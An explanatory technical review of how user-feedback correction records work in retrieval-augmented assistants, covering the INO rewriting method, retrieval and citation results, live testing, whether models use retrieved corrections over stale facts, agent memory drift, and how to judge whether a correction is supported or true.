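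Of the 100 records in the main test, 56 passed in the first round, 32 in the second and 12 in the third. The published algorithm runs the first round before any rewriting, so those 56 records needed only the added questions. INO's advantage over simple expansion comes from the other 44.

The probe questions stay the same in every round, and the rewriting model receives the ones that failed. After the first round they are no longer a fair test, because the model can tailor the record to their wording. Hazoom and colleagues therefore evaluated the finished records with separate questions.

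### The password record, from complaint to final version

Hazoom and colleagues' password example shows what the rewriting adds. The user complained that, in version 8.2 of the portal, only a Workspace Owner can reset a teammate's password from the admin panel.

The first record stated that rule correctly. Even with five questions added, it failed on the probe "user reset isn't working for my team lead" because the search ranked a general help article on resetting your own password higher. That article matched the words "reset" and "isn't working". The model compared the two texts and rewrote the record to make the difference clearer.

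| Part | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Password reset role restriction in portal v8.2" | Adds that the rule concerns the admin panel and other users' passwords, and names the Workspace Owner |
| Body | Only Workspace Owners can reset another user's password; Analysts can view the team but can't start a reset | Repeats the rule, then adds that the reset action is hidden from Analysts and that the rule doesn't cover resetting your own password at the login screen |
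| Added questions | Some general ones, such as "Workspace Owner vs Analyst capabilities" | All about resets, including one on a button that is "greyed out" for Analysts |

The new version passed every probe question in the next round. Comparing the record with its competitor clearly helped, because nothing in the original complaint suggested that people might confuse the two kinds of reset. But the new version also mentions a hidden action and a greyed-out button, neither of which was in the complaint, and a button can't be both hidden and greyed out. One of these details may have come from the context given to the model, though the paper doesn't show their source. A reviewer should check both before approving the record.

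### How much the rewriting helped

Hazoom and colleagues compared INO with four simpler kinds of record on questions not used to write the records. They took 110 real questions from five months of past customer traffic. GPT-5.4, which had not written the records, produced another 300 by rewording the original questions with vocabulary from each customer's documents. They also tested all five kinds of record on 160 cases from the agent that reads support tickets. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of cases in which the search returned the record, and the second is the percentage in which the answer cited it.

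| Record | Real questions | Generated questions | Support tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain record | 52.3 / 41.3 | 64.1 / 57.3 | 35.1 / 29.7 |
| With the user's question, reworded | 67.0 / 50.7 | 76.1 / 68.5 | 42.0 / 37.8 |
| With five likely questions | 67.8 / 52.0 | 86.4 / 77.0 | 48.8 / 44.2 |
| With the reworded question and four likely ones | 72.9 / 58.9 | 89.4 / 81.5 | 63.3 / 58.5 |
| INO | 77.3 / 68.1 | 93.7 / 86.1 | 78.2 / 70.4 |

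The order is the same in every column, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the added questions account for 20.6 of the 25.0 points that INO gained in retrieval on real questions. The testing and rewriting added the other 4.4 points, or about five questions out of 110. The rewriting helped citation more, adding 9.2 points.

INO also helped more with support tickets, where it raised retrieval from 63.3% to 78.2%. A ticket is a long exchange that may cover several problems, so the words that matter are harder to pick out. However, the paper doesn't describe a separate set of later tickets for this test, so the 160 cases may be the same tickets that led to the corrections. If so, the fair comparison is with the 100 original chat questions, where INO raised retrieval from 67.6% to 97.0%.

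The real questions are the best guide to everyday use, but they probably leave out the hardest cases. The software selected the past questions closest to each original by embedding, then kept those that a reranker also scored as very similar. This would have dropped a question from a customer who needed the same fact but described the problem quite differently. Some of the real questions that were kept may not have needed the correction at all, since the paper mentions a manual check only for the generated ones.

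Retrieving and citing a record doesn't guarantee a better answer, so Hazoom and colleagues had a language model judge the answers to the held-out questions. With INO, 73.4% of answers addressed the user's correction, compared with 52.2% for plain records. The share of answers that lost important correct content from the original answer fell from 15.6% to 11.6%. Three in-house annotators labelled 100 of the judge's decisions, and the judge agreed well with their majority (Cohen's kappa above 0.80), though only after the researchers had adjusted its prompt. Nobody had written correct answers for these cases, so the judge used the user's comment as the standard, and the scores don't show whether the corrections were true.

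INO costs about $0.31 per record and takes under two minutes, compared with about $0.012 for each of the simpler kinds. None of these adds any delay when a customer asks a question. The extra cost is small for a company that also pays people to review each record, and it seems most worthwhile for support tickets. An operator with a tight budget would lose fairly little on ordinary questions by adding only five questions.

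All of these results come from Mosaic AI, which built and sells the system. The corpora and questions belong to its customers, and the prompts contain customers' examples, so the company has published none of them, and nobody outside it can repeat the tests. All the tests used the same search system and only English text.

### The live test

Hazoom and colleagues also tested the records on customers. For five days they hid the records from a random 20% of users and compared how often each group gave an answer a thumbs-up. They used a *difference-in-differences* analysis, which takes the change from the previous week among users without the records and subtracts the change among users with them, to remove effects common to both groups. Hiding the records reduced the tendency to give a thumbs-up by 11.44% (p = 0.055). If the records made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least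 this large about 5.5% of the time.

That is suggestive evidence that users preferred answers from an assistant that had the records. Random assignment is a strength, and few systems in this field have been tested in any live comparison. But the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the paper doesn't report the number of users, the number of ratings, or the underlying rates. Users of most assistants rarely give a thumbs-up, so five days may have produced few.

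The test compared having records with having none, so it doesn't show that customers benefited from INO's rewriting. Plain records, or records with five added questions, might have done as well. The test also covered only questions likely to retrieve a record. The effect on all of the assistant's answers would be much smaller, since most questions are unrelated to any correction.

The test also measured approval, which doesn't establish accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that assistants were very good at persuading people of false answers to science questions, but were less persuasive when people could learn from outside feedback how reliable the assistant had been.

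This last point is somewhat reassuring about Hazoom and colleagues' test, because most of their users are specialists who will often try the advice and see whether it works. But if a false belief is common among a company's staff, they may well give a thumbs-up to a record that repeats it.

### Records that come up too often

A record can also be too easy to find. Suppose someone adds "How do refunds work?" to the record of the 14-day refund period. The system may then retrieve that record when customers ask how long a refund takes to reach their bank, or why a shop refused one. The record doesn't answer either question, but it takes up space in the context, and the model may wrongly answer "14 days" to the first.

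INO's design encourages this because every probe question is one that the record should match, so a broader record can only score better. Even the password example is doubtful. "User reset isn't working for my team lead" could easily mean that the team lead can't reset their own password. The general help article would then be the right result, but the method treated it as a competitor that the record should outrank.

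Hazoom and colleagues later checked for this problem by putting 1,400 random customer questions to the assistant with the new records in place. The search returned a record for 20 of the questions, and 12 answers cited one. The researchers read all 20 cases and judged that each question was about the subject of the correction. This is a good result, but the corpora probably held few new records at the time, since the main test had 100 across seven customers, or about 14 each. Finding no false matches in 1,400 questions is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. In the worst case, if that rate grew in proportion to the number of records, a customer with 1,400 records could see an irrelevant one in about a fifth of its searches. The check would therefore need repeating as records accumulate.

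When embeddings are lists of hundreds of numbers, a few entries tend to lie close to many others. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) explains that these *hubs* can turn up in the results of many unrelated questions. *HypRAG* (2026) measured the effect with 6,980 questions and 100,000 passages. With one embedding method, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the top ten results for any question. At least 30% had to be left out because there were only 69,800 places, but the rest were left out because the same few passages appeared repeatedly. Vague records seem most likely to become hubs, because their embeddings aren't strongly tied to any one subject.

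Correction records also have several of the features that Fayyaz and colleagues found make embedding models rank a text higher. They are short, they begin with the product's name, and the added questions repeat it. The most extreme test compared a passage containing the answer with a short text that repeated the name from the question but didn't answer it. The models ranked the passage with the answer higher less than 10% of the time. When a language model received the texts that the search ranked higher, it did worse than with no documents. A record whose added questions go beyond its body could have the same effect. For example, the early password record includes "Workspace Owner vs Analyst capabilities", but the only information it has about those roles is who can reset a password.

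One remedy is to include questions in the trial run that the record should *not* match. For the refund record, these could include "When will my refund reach my bank?" and "How do I return a faulty laptop?" The record would pass only if it appeared in the results for the questions it should match and not in the results for these. The documents that ranked above it in earlier rounds would be a good source of such questions, since each correctly answers some other question.

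Another approach is to limit where the software looks, but a question sent to the wrong section of a corpus can't reach its answer. For this reason, when Subedi and colleagues searched just one section per question in a collection built from nine public sources, the share of correct answers fell from 78.2% to 56.4%. Searching the most likely sections alongside the whole corpus, and merging the results, raised it to 82.7%. An operator could treat the corrections for each product as a section in the same way. A new record would then compete with fewer documents in the search of its own section, and the rest of the corpus would still be searched.

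## Whether the model uses a correction it has retrieved

*Uptake* is whether the model's answer reflects a correction that the search has retrieved. A correction can fail at this point even when the search works well. In Intel's test of FLARE, for example, the search found relevant feedback for 95% of the questions, but only 61% of the answers used it. The two steps multiply:

share of answers that reflect a correction = share of questions that retrieve it × share of those in which the model uses it

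Hazoom and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the second factor, if citing a record counts as using it. On real customer questions, their assistant cited about 79% of the plain records its search returned and about 88% of those rewritten with INO. The estimate is rough because an answer can cite a record and still get the fact wrong.

Suppose the search has found the record that the refund period is now 14 days. The model could still answer "30 days" because it learned the old policy in training, or because the search also returned the old policy page. It could also fail to apply the new period to a question the record doesn't directly answer, such as whether a customer can still return a gift bought three weeks ago.

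### When the model learned something different in training

Older models often ignored text that contradicted their training. *BlindToChange* (2026) recounts that Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name and found that models tended to give the answer they had memorised. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that language models would accept coherent evidence against what they had learned. But according to *ViAdminShift* (2026), they also found that models often gave the answer from their training when the context supported both that answer and a conflicting one.

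Recent tests suggest that what a model learned in training rarely stops it from following a correction when the correction is the only document supplied. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy for which the right answer had changed. Their example of a change in law is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. When given a document with the current answer, four open models followed it 97–100% of the time.

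But models also follow documents that are out of date. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly on its own and added a document supporting an outdated answer. Without an instruction to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When told to follow the document over prior knowledge, they abandoned 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document.

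Operators generally want an assistant to follow the company's documents instead of its training, and corrections depend on this behavior, so it isn't obvious that a model should behave differently. But an instruction to follow documents also makes the assistant more likely to repeat an old refund policy if the search finds the old page and misses the correction record.

### When the search also returns the old fact

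A model uses a correction much less reliably when the old version appears beside it. To measure this, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave the model numbered statements and told it that higher numbers were newer and replaced lower ones. For example, one statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd. The right answer in the test was Kyd, although Beaumarchais wrote the play.

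In one experiment, two models answered 74 questions, each accompanied by the new statement of a fact and three unrelated statements. Both models answered every question correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered only 33 correctly, while the newer and larger Qwen3-14B answered 65. In all 50 mistakes, the models gave the old value.

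Both models answered every question correctly when the old statement was absent, even though many of the answers contradicted what they had learned, so training alone did not visibly reduce accuracy. But because the old statements were often true in the real world, the experiment can't separate their effect on the later drop from the effect of training that supported them. A private refund policy that no model saw in training may be easier to correct.

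Retrieving more text made the problem worse. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B received either about four or about 34 statements per question, always including the new fact. Accuracy fell from 45% with the smaller set to 32% with the larger one. On questions with an old version of the fact, it fell from 25.7% to 12.2%. If an assistant is ignoring a correction, retrieving more passages is unlikely to fix the problem.

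### Shepard's tests of corrections beside an old text

The most detailed experiments on whether a model uses a correction are in Shepard's *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026). When many users ask about the same documents, an operator can save computing time by storing the model's internal state after it reads them, called a *key-value cache*, and reusing it for each question. If a fact changes, the operator must either rebuild the saved state or supply a correction alongside it. Shepard tested supplying a correction with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. In some tests the model used the saved state, and in others it read the old text again, which is closer to ordinary RAG.

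Each text was about 6,000 tokens long, described invented people, projects and places, and contained one outdated fact. Alongside each text, Shepard placed between 1 and 512 one-sentence updates. Exactly one update corrected the outdated fact, and the others revised different facts of the same kind. The main questions had two steps, so the model had to combine facts from separate paragraphs.

Shepard started with 328 questions, all of which the model answered wrongly from the old text, and kept the 228 that the model answered correctly from a fully corrected text. This selection fixes the score at 0% without a correction and 100% with the fully corrected text. The results measure how many of these failures a correction repairs, so they aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy.

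A single correction repaired about 34% of these failures, whether Shepard pasted it as text or wrote it into the saved state. When Shepard pasted all 512 updates, the figure fell to 9%, and the model gave the old answer 64% of the time. Most of this fall came from the competing revisions, because an equal amount of text containing no revisions lowered the figure far less. Using a search to select the most relevant of the 512 updates raised the figure to only 23.5%, even though the search always ranked the right update first.

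Questions about a single fact were easier. One correction repaired about 63% of failures, and this rose to about 80% with 32 updates in the context. Shepard didn't test neutral text on these questions, so it isn't clear why more updates helped.

#### How the wording of an update affected its use

Shepard then gave the model one update at a time and varied its wording.

| Form of the correction | Share of failures repaired |
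|---|---|
| Realistic sentence in the style of the old text | About 34% |
| The new fact on its own | 44.4% |
| A labelled value that doesn't mention the question | 10.6% |
| A sentence that names the question it answers | 92.9% |
| A template with the question and a "verified current finding" | 92.4% |

Naming the question has a very large effect, which appeared again on a new set of texts. Part of the reason is that when an update contains a two-step question and its answer, the model no longer has to notice that the corrected fact matters or connect it with anything else.

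The model also did little to check such an update. When Shepard put a false value in the template beside the right question, the model adopted it 87.7% of the time, compared with 0.9% without an update. It never gave the true answer. Wording that makes a correct record more effective would therefore help a false one nearly as much, however it got into the store.

#### Whether the results apply to ordinary RAG

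Shepard's results don't depend on saving the model's state, since a single correction worked just as often when pasted in as text. But the tests differ from ordinary RAG in other ways. A typical RAG system gives the model a few short passages, while Shepard's model had a long, coherent text that contradicted the correction. In the multiple-choice tests, Shepard took the option the model gave the highest probability, so the model couldn't work through the two steps before answering.

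How often a correction works also depends on the model. Shepard ran a smaller check with Qwen3-8B, using the 141 questions that passed the same screening for that model. A realistic correction repaired 58.2% of failures, a much higher rate than with Llama. The template, which names the question, still did better, repairing 94.3%. Stronger models may narrow the gap further.

Hazoom and colleagues' figures support the same conclusion. Their assistant cited between 76% and 81% of the retrieved records that had added questions but no further rewriting, about the same share as for plain records. In that commercial system, adding questions clearly helped the search but seems to have had little effect on whether the model used the retrieved records. The comparison is rough because the search retrieved each kind of record for a different set of questions.

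### State drift in agents with long memories

Similar failures occur in *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps or sessions and keep a memory of earlier ones. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term *state drift* for when the current fact is in the context but the agent acts on an old or incomplete version. They used language models to sort failures from existing tests by cause.

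| Test | Failures examined | Share due to state drift |
|---|---|---|
| MemoryArena, shopping | 200 | 63.5% |
| MemoryArena, search | 200 | 38.5% |
| MemoryArena, travel | 200 | 19.0% |
| LongMemEval, with all the evidence supplied | 36 | 44.4% |

These are shares of failures, so they can make the problem look more common than it is. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions, and 16 of those failures, or about 5% of all questions, counted as drift.

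Drift also includes errors other than ignored corrections. In one case, a user had mentioned three fish tanks, including a small one set up for a friend's child, but when asked how many there were, the agent answered two. Nothing had replaced the fact about the third tank, but the user had discussed another tank much more often. Two of the eight failures on LongMemEval questions about updated facts counted as drift, compared with ten of the 14 on questions that combined several conversations.

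The labels are also uncertain. Cohen's kappa for whether the LongMemEval failures were drift was 0.67 when the same model judged them twice, and 0.37 when GPT-4o was the second judge. The 44.4% in the table includes only the failures that both models labelled as drift. Two people also labelled 12 failures, a sample weighted towards disputed cases. The model had labelled six of these as drift, while one person labelled one as drift and the other labelled three. Fan and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits.

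More reasoning did not clearly help. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 84% of 50 LongMemEval questions correctly without its reasoning mode and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *BlindToChange* describes a related finding by Wallat and colleagues (2026): the models they tested reasoned about whether a fact had changed but rarely used that reasoning in their answers.

### Telling the model which version is current

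Ahmed and colleagues found that putting a date on a passage had only a small effect on models' answers. They asked about 50 pieces of official guidance as of two dates, one while the guidance applied and one after it had been replaced, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The models changed their answers only a little more often than if they had ignored the date.

The models did much better if the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying. Qwen2.5-72B then switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched correctly in 47 when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less. A publication date doesn't show whether a later policy replaced the guidance, so the model has to work that out.

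For the refund policy, "updated 1 March 2026" is therefore weaker than "The 30-day period ended on 28 February 2026." That sentence probably works best beside the old passage, since Ahmed and colleagues tested this kind of statement with the old evidence. Software could add it whenever the search returns the old page.

The software could also favour newer documents before the model reads anything. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with sets of one current and two outdated documents. When they ranked documents by both relevance and recency, using accurate dates, the share of correct answers that the documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could push outdated documents up the ranking. This could easily happen if a system uses each file's last upload date, because an old policy would look new after every import.

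Removing the old fact from the context is more reliable if the system knows which fact is old. Fan and colleagues built a memory system, StateMem, that marks replaced facts and withholds them from the model. They tested it on StateMemBench, a set of long conversations designed to mislead a reader who misses a change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a version that only extracted and stored facts scored 17.4%. Marking replaced facts raised the score to 29.8%, the largest gain from any part of the system. However, the researchers designed both the misleading conversations and a method suited to them, and they describe the gains as an upper limit.

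*MoM* (2026) found a similar benefit from recording how a disagreement ended. In its test, two reports placed an object in different locations, and a later check settled where it was. A system that kept only the original text had to resolve the conflict again for every question. It noticed the conflict in 96.4% of cases but answered correctly after the check only 57.1% of the time. When the memory recorded the outcome, accuracy was 97.9%.

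If outdated facts haven't been marked, the software can ask the model to identify the current ones before it answers. Fan and colleagues wrote a prompt that makes the model trace revisions by listing each relevant value, every change to it and the current version. They tested it with keyword search and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 60 StateMemBench scenarios. Accuracy was 21.7% with the search results alone. When the model also received the full conversation, accuracy was 48.3% with a general note-taking prompt and 70.0% with the revision-tracing prompt. On LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores with the two prompts were within 5 points of each other. The weaker Qwen-3.5-9B scored 12 to 25 points higher with the revision-tracing prompt, depending on the search or memory system, which suggests that strong models need this help less.

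An old fact is sometimes the right answer, though. A customer who bought something on 10 February may still be entitled to 30 days, so a system that always hides the old policy would give that customer the wrong answer. The system has to check the purchase date as well as which policy is newest.

### When the answer depends on a corrected fact

Correcting one fact can change the answers to many other questions. If a country has a new prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the prime minister?" changes too. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) tests this with questions that require two to four linked facts, at least one of which has changed.

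The first method tested was knowledge editing. After a technique called MEMIT changed its weights, GPT-J, a small open model, recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the linked questions correctly. Before editing, it answered 40.5% correctly based on the original facts. The scoring was generous, since a model needed to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly.

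Zhong and colleagues then tried leaving the weights alone and storing the new facts outside the model. Their method, MeLLo, works through a question in steps:

1. **Splitting the question.** The model writes a smaller question, such as "Who is the British prime minister?"
2. **Answering from training.** It gives a provisional answer, such as Boris Johnson.
3. **Searching.** The software finds the stored fact closest to that smaller question, such as that Rishi Sunak is prime minister.
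4. **Checking.** The model decides whether the stored fact contradicts its answer and, if so, changes it.
5. **Continuing.** It uses the result in the next question, "Who is Rishi Sunak's spouse?", and repeats the process until it can answer the original question.

Splitting the question also helps the search, because a question about a spouse may not retrieve a record about an election. The table gives the percentage of linked questions answered correctly. The first figure in each pair is for a memory with the changes for one test case, and the second is for a memory with the changes for all test cases.

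| Model and method | Invented changes | Real changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, edited weights (MEMIT) | 11.8 → 5.4 | 4.8 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J with MeLLo | 38.9 → 14.2 | 85.9 → 30.7 |
| GPT-3.5 with MeLLo | 52.1 → 30.9 | 91.1 → 85.5 |

MeLLo handled real changes better than invented ones, probably in part because each question involved only one real change, while some of the invented cases changed up to four facts. The stronger model also did much better with a large store of corrections. These models are old, but the results are an early sign that external corrections can carry through to answers that depend on them if the system searches at each step.

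CoT2Edit, a more recent method, trains the model to do this reasoning. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. After this training, new facts go into an external store and the model's weights stay fixed. On MQuAKE's linked questions, the models scored about 92%, compared with 79–84% for the best alternative.

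That result is weaker evidence because 2,000 of the training examples also came from MQuAKE. The tests on CounterFact, a different dataset, are more informative. On questions related to the changed facts, the trained models scored 92–95%, while the same system without training scored 47–58%. All three models were fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion weights, and larger models may need less special training to reason from a retrieved fact.

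*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 ways of updating small models with results from cancer trials. For example, a model might learn that one drug combination works less well than another for colon cancer. The researchers then reversed the comparison, asked for it in an open-ended answer, or asked the model to recommend a treatment. Many methods improved answers to the original question, but none meaningfully improved the open-ended comparisons or the recommendations.

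Retrieval was one of the methods that failed, largely because it often didn't find the evidence. Keyword search put the right evidence in its top three results only about 40% of the time. When Thede and colleagues placed the correct evidence in the context, scores rose by about 20 to 50 points on every kind of task. Even small models could use a new fact in other ways when it was in the context, although they still made mistakes.

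Some stored facts follow from others. In one of Fan and colleagues' scenarios, a project needs five external annotators because it has 1,600 annotations to make. If the number of annotations changes, the number of annotators may have to change too. StateMem records such links and flags the second fact for checking when the first changes. Flagging helped with some questions but caused errors on others where the old answer was still right. Removing the feature changed the overall score by only about one point in either direction.

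An operator can reduce the need for the model to do some of this reasoning by adding common consequences to the record. The record for the refund period, for example, could state that a customer can no longer return a gift bought three weeks ago under the standard policy. Shepard's results suggest that a model is much more likely to use a correction that directly answers the question. But someone has to check each added consequence, and it may become false when the policy changes again.

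## Records that say more than the evidence supports, and corrections that are false

A correction record can be wrong because its writer, usually a language model, added something the user never said, or because the user was mistaken. A reviewer can catch additions by comparing the record with the feedback, conversation and documents it was based on. The record has *support* if those sources establish everything in it. Catching a user's mistake requires finding out what is true.

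Suppose a shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 March 2026 to match a competitor. A record of this change can be true even if the available evidence doesn't support it, or false even if the evidence does.

| Customer's comment | Record | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's 14 days now" | The refund period is now 14 days | Yes | Yes |
| "It's 60 days" | The refund period is 60 days | Yes | No |
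| "It's 14 days now" | The refund period has been 14 days since 1 March 2026 | No, the comment gives no date | Yes, by luck |
| "It's 14 days now" | The shop cut the refund period to 14 days because of fraud | No, the comment gives no reason | No |

Checking whether the evidence supports a record is easier than checking whether the correction is true, because the evidence is in the operator's own logs. Language models are still bad at checking support.

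### Checking a record claim by claim

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) is the most detailed study of whether the evidence supports a record. It examines notes that AI agents write about long conversations, not records made from user feedback. The two tasks are similar because in both, a model condenses an exchange into a short entry, and later answers may rely on that entry without the original.

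Their method, DerivAudit, splits a note into *semantic obligations*, which are all the things that must hold for the whole note to be supported. Take the note "The user moved to Boston because of the new job." It has at least three:

- the user moved to Boston
- the user got the new job
- the job was the reason for the move

The first two might come from different conversations. If the user moved to be near family and found the job later, both are true and the note is still wrong. Dates and status count too, so a plan to move doesn't support the claim that somebody moved. For a note *m* and evidence *E*, the rule is

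*Y*(*m*, *E*) = 1 if *E* supports every obligation in *m*, and 0 otherwise

Two copies of a language model labelled each obligation by answering whether it was clear enough to judge, whether any set of passages established it, and whether any set established the opposite. Asking the last two separately stops a labeller from treating missing evidence as evidence against a claim. A third copy settled disagreements, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of the labels.

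The faults in real notes were often small. One user had done engine swaps on a car and was "learning about" body modifications, but the note listed the body modifications as finished work. Another was learning the violin and had played the piano for about four months, but the note recorded those months as violin experience. The passages that the writer cited for the violin note seemed to support it, and the mistake was clear only from the wider conversation.

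### What the audit found

Liu and Zhao audited 400 unedited notes, 200 from each of two public collections of long conversations. They judged each note first against the passages its writer had cited, then against those plus up to 12 more that a keyword search found earlier in the conversation.

| | LoCoMo | HaluMem-Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that the citations alone didn't support | 42.5% | 51.0% |
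| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Notes still unsupported | 17% | 21% |

A reviewer who read only the citations would therefore have discarded many good notes. This is a reason to store the whole exchange along with the user's comment. Some of the remaining 17–21% may also have had support that the search missed.

The next test was whether a model could decide which notes to store. Of the 391 notes with a settled label, 313 were supported and 78 were not. Three open models judged them in three ways: from the citations, from the wider history, and from the wider history with the obligations listed.

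| Model | Method | Unsupported notes accepted | Supported notes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% |
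| | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% |

Even the fullest check was a very weak filter, as the models accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported notes. It would have reduced the share of stored notes that were unsupported from 20% to between about 14% and 18%, and the models would have discarded 8 to 29 good notes. Larger commercial models may do better, but the study didn't include any.

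Notes built from plausible facts seem to mislead the models. In a test with 70 matched sets of examples, Liu and Zhao scattered true facts through a conversation and wrote notes that joined them in ways the conversation didn't justify. Qwen caught only 8.6% of these notes when it judged each one as a whole and 11.4% when it had the list of obligations. When irrelevant passages of the same length replaced the true facts, the share of bad notes that Qwen accepted fell from 65–88% to 0–10%, depending on the method, so length and distance weren't the main problem.

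Checking each fact separately didn't solve this. In another controlled test, Qwen detected 16.5% of unsupported relations that way, and Gemma and Llama detected none. For example, the method can confirm a move to Boston and a job without checking the claim that one was the reason for the other.

Adding more checks can make a model reject supported notes. Liu and Zhao took supported notes and, without changing them, asked the models to verify four more statements, all known to be true. Qwen's acceptance rate hardly moved, from 99.4% to 98.1%, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%. Each extra check gives the model another chance to wrongly reject a true statement. This is another reason to limit each correction record to a single fact, since a shorter record needs fewer checks.

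When a model first wrote the notes, 7–8% had the wrong timing and 12–16% confused plans, possibilities and completed events. After four rounds of merging and rewriting, these figures rose to 70–91% and 78–93%. The notes and settings also changed between rounds, so the rewriting may not explain all of the increase.

Finally, the researchers asked models questions with a correct note, a distorted note or no note in the context. Distorting the note raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and omitting it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it. Large effects were likely because the researchers had chosen questions whose answers depended on the note. But the result does show that rejecting good notes also does harm, which for correction records means leaving the old error in place.

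### When the writer makes a claim sound more certain

The record "A customer reported that the refund period is 60 days" is supported and true even if the customer is wrong. Shortening it to "The refund period is 60 days" turns it into a statement of policy, which is false if the customer is wrong.

AI agents often overstate users' claims when saving them. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models as personal agents that decide what to write down for later chats. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave a user's claim more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. In 25.0% of runs, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% of runs in which it had not.

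In four model families, the latest generation saved the claim less often (10–30% of runs) than earlier generations did (18–62%). Most of the claims were contestable opinions and preferences, so the rates for plain facts, such as a refund period, could be quite different.

Losing the source also makes it harder to settle a conflict later. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short scenarios that paired a fact with a reliable correction, a rumour or a mere mention of another value. Most systems did better on questions about the current value than on questions about who had supplied it or which value conflicted with it. This is another reason to store provenance in its own field, where the model that rewrites the text can't drop it.

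### How likely is it that a correction is right?

A fully supported record is still false if the user was mistaken. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who dismissed factually correct answers about COVID vaccines as propaganda, and two cases in which users preferred the answer with the most mistakes. It also describes an expert in Italian comics who kept testing the model until it invented something. An operator often can't tell from the comment alone which kind of user wrote it.

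Bayes' rule shows how much one correction should count. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that 15% of an assistant's answers are wrong, and that users correct 30% of wrong answers but also "correct" 3% of right ones. The probability that a corrected answer really was wrong is

(0.15 × 0.30) / (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.03) = 0.045 / 0.0705 ≈ 64%

Now suppose that the operator improves the assistant until only 2% of its answers are wrong, and users behave exactly as before.

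| For every 10,000 answers | 15% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 1,500 | 200 |
| Wrong answers that a user corrects | 450 | 60 |
| Right answers that a user "corrects" | 255 | 294 |
| Chance that a corrected answer was wrong | 64% | 17% |
| Chance after two independent corrections | 95% | 67% |

Users are equally careful in both cases, but the second assistant makes fewer real errors for them to find, so mistaken corrections make up most of the total. A better assistant therefore needs stricter checks. Two independent corrections are enough for 95% confidence with the first assistant, while the second needs three. An operator who published single corrections automatically without trouble could do harm by keeping that rule after an upgrade. About 83% of those corrections would be mistaken, and in *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a store with 75%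 of its answers wrong was already worse on average than no expert feedback.

Real users comment far less often than 30% of the time, but the result depends on the ratio between the two rates, here ten to one, so rates of 3% and 0.3% would give the same 64%. The ratio could easily be lower. When users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 flagged messages as nonsensical, crowdworkers rated more than half of those messages as good. An operator can estimate the ratio by having someone check a random sample of answers, both corrected and uncorrected.

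Customers who don't object are also evidence. If ten customers saw the same answer and only one objected, the 64% would fall to about 9% at the original rates, since a wrong answer should have drawn more complaints. At the lower rates it would fall only to 58%, because hardly anyone comments whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Why agreement can mislead

The 95% for two corrections assumes that the two users acted independently. Suppose instead that both got their figure from the same old leaflet. Once one user has wrongly corrected the answer, the chance that the next does the same might be 30% instead of 3%. Users also correct answers that really are wrong 30% of the time, so the second correction adds no evidence and the probability stays at 64%. Colleagues who attended the same training session can share a mistake in the same way.

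Users who submit a false correction may have learned the error from the assistant. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested how well people found the right answer after a chatbot had given them a wrong one. People who trusted the chatbot more did worse, and so did people who considered themselves more familiar with the subject. Ten confident users who agree may therefore be repeating one mistake, and asking them how well they know the subject won't necessarily reveal it.

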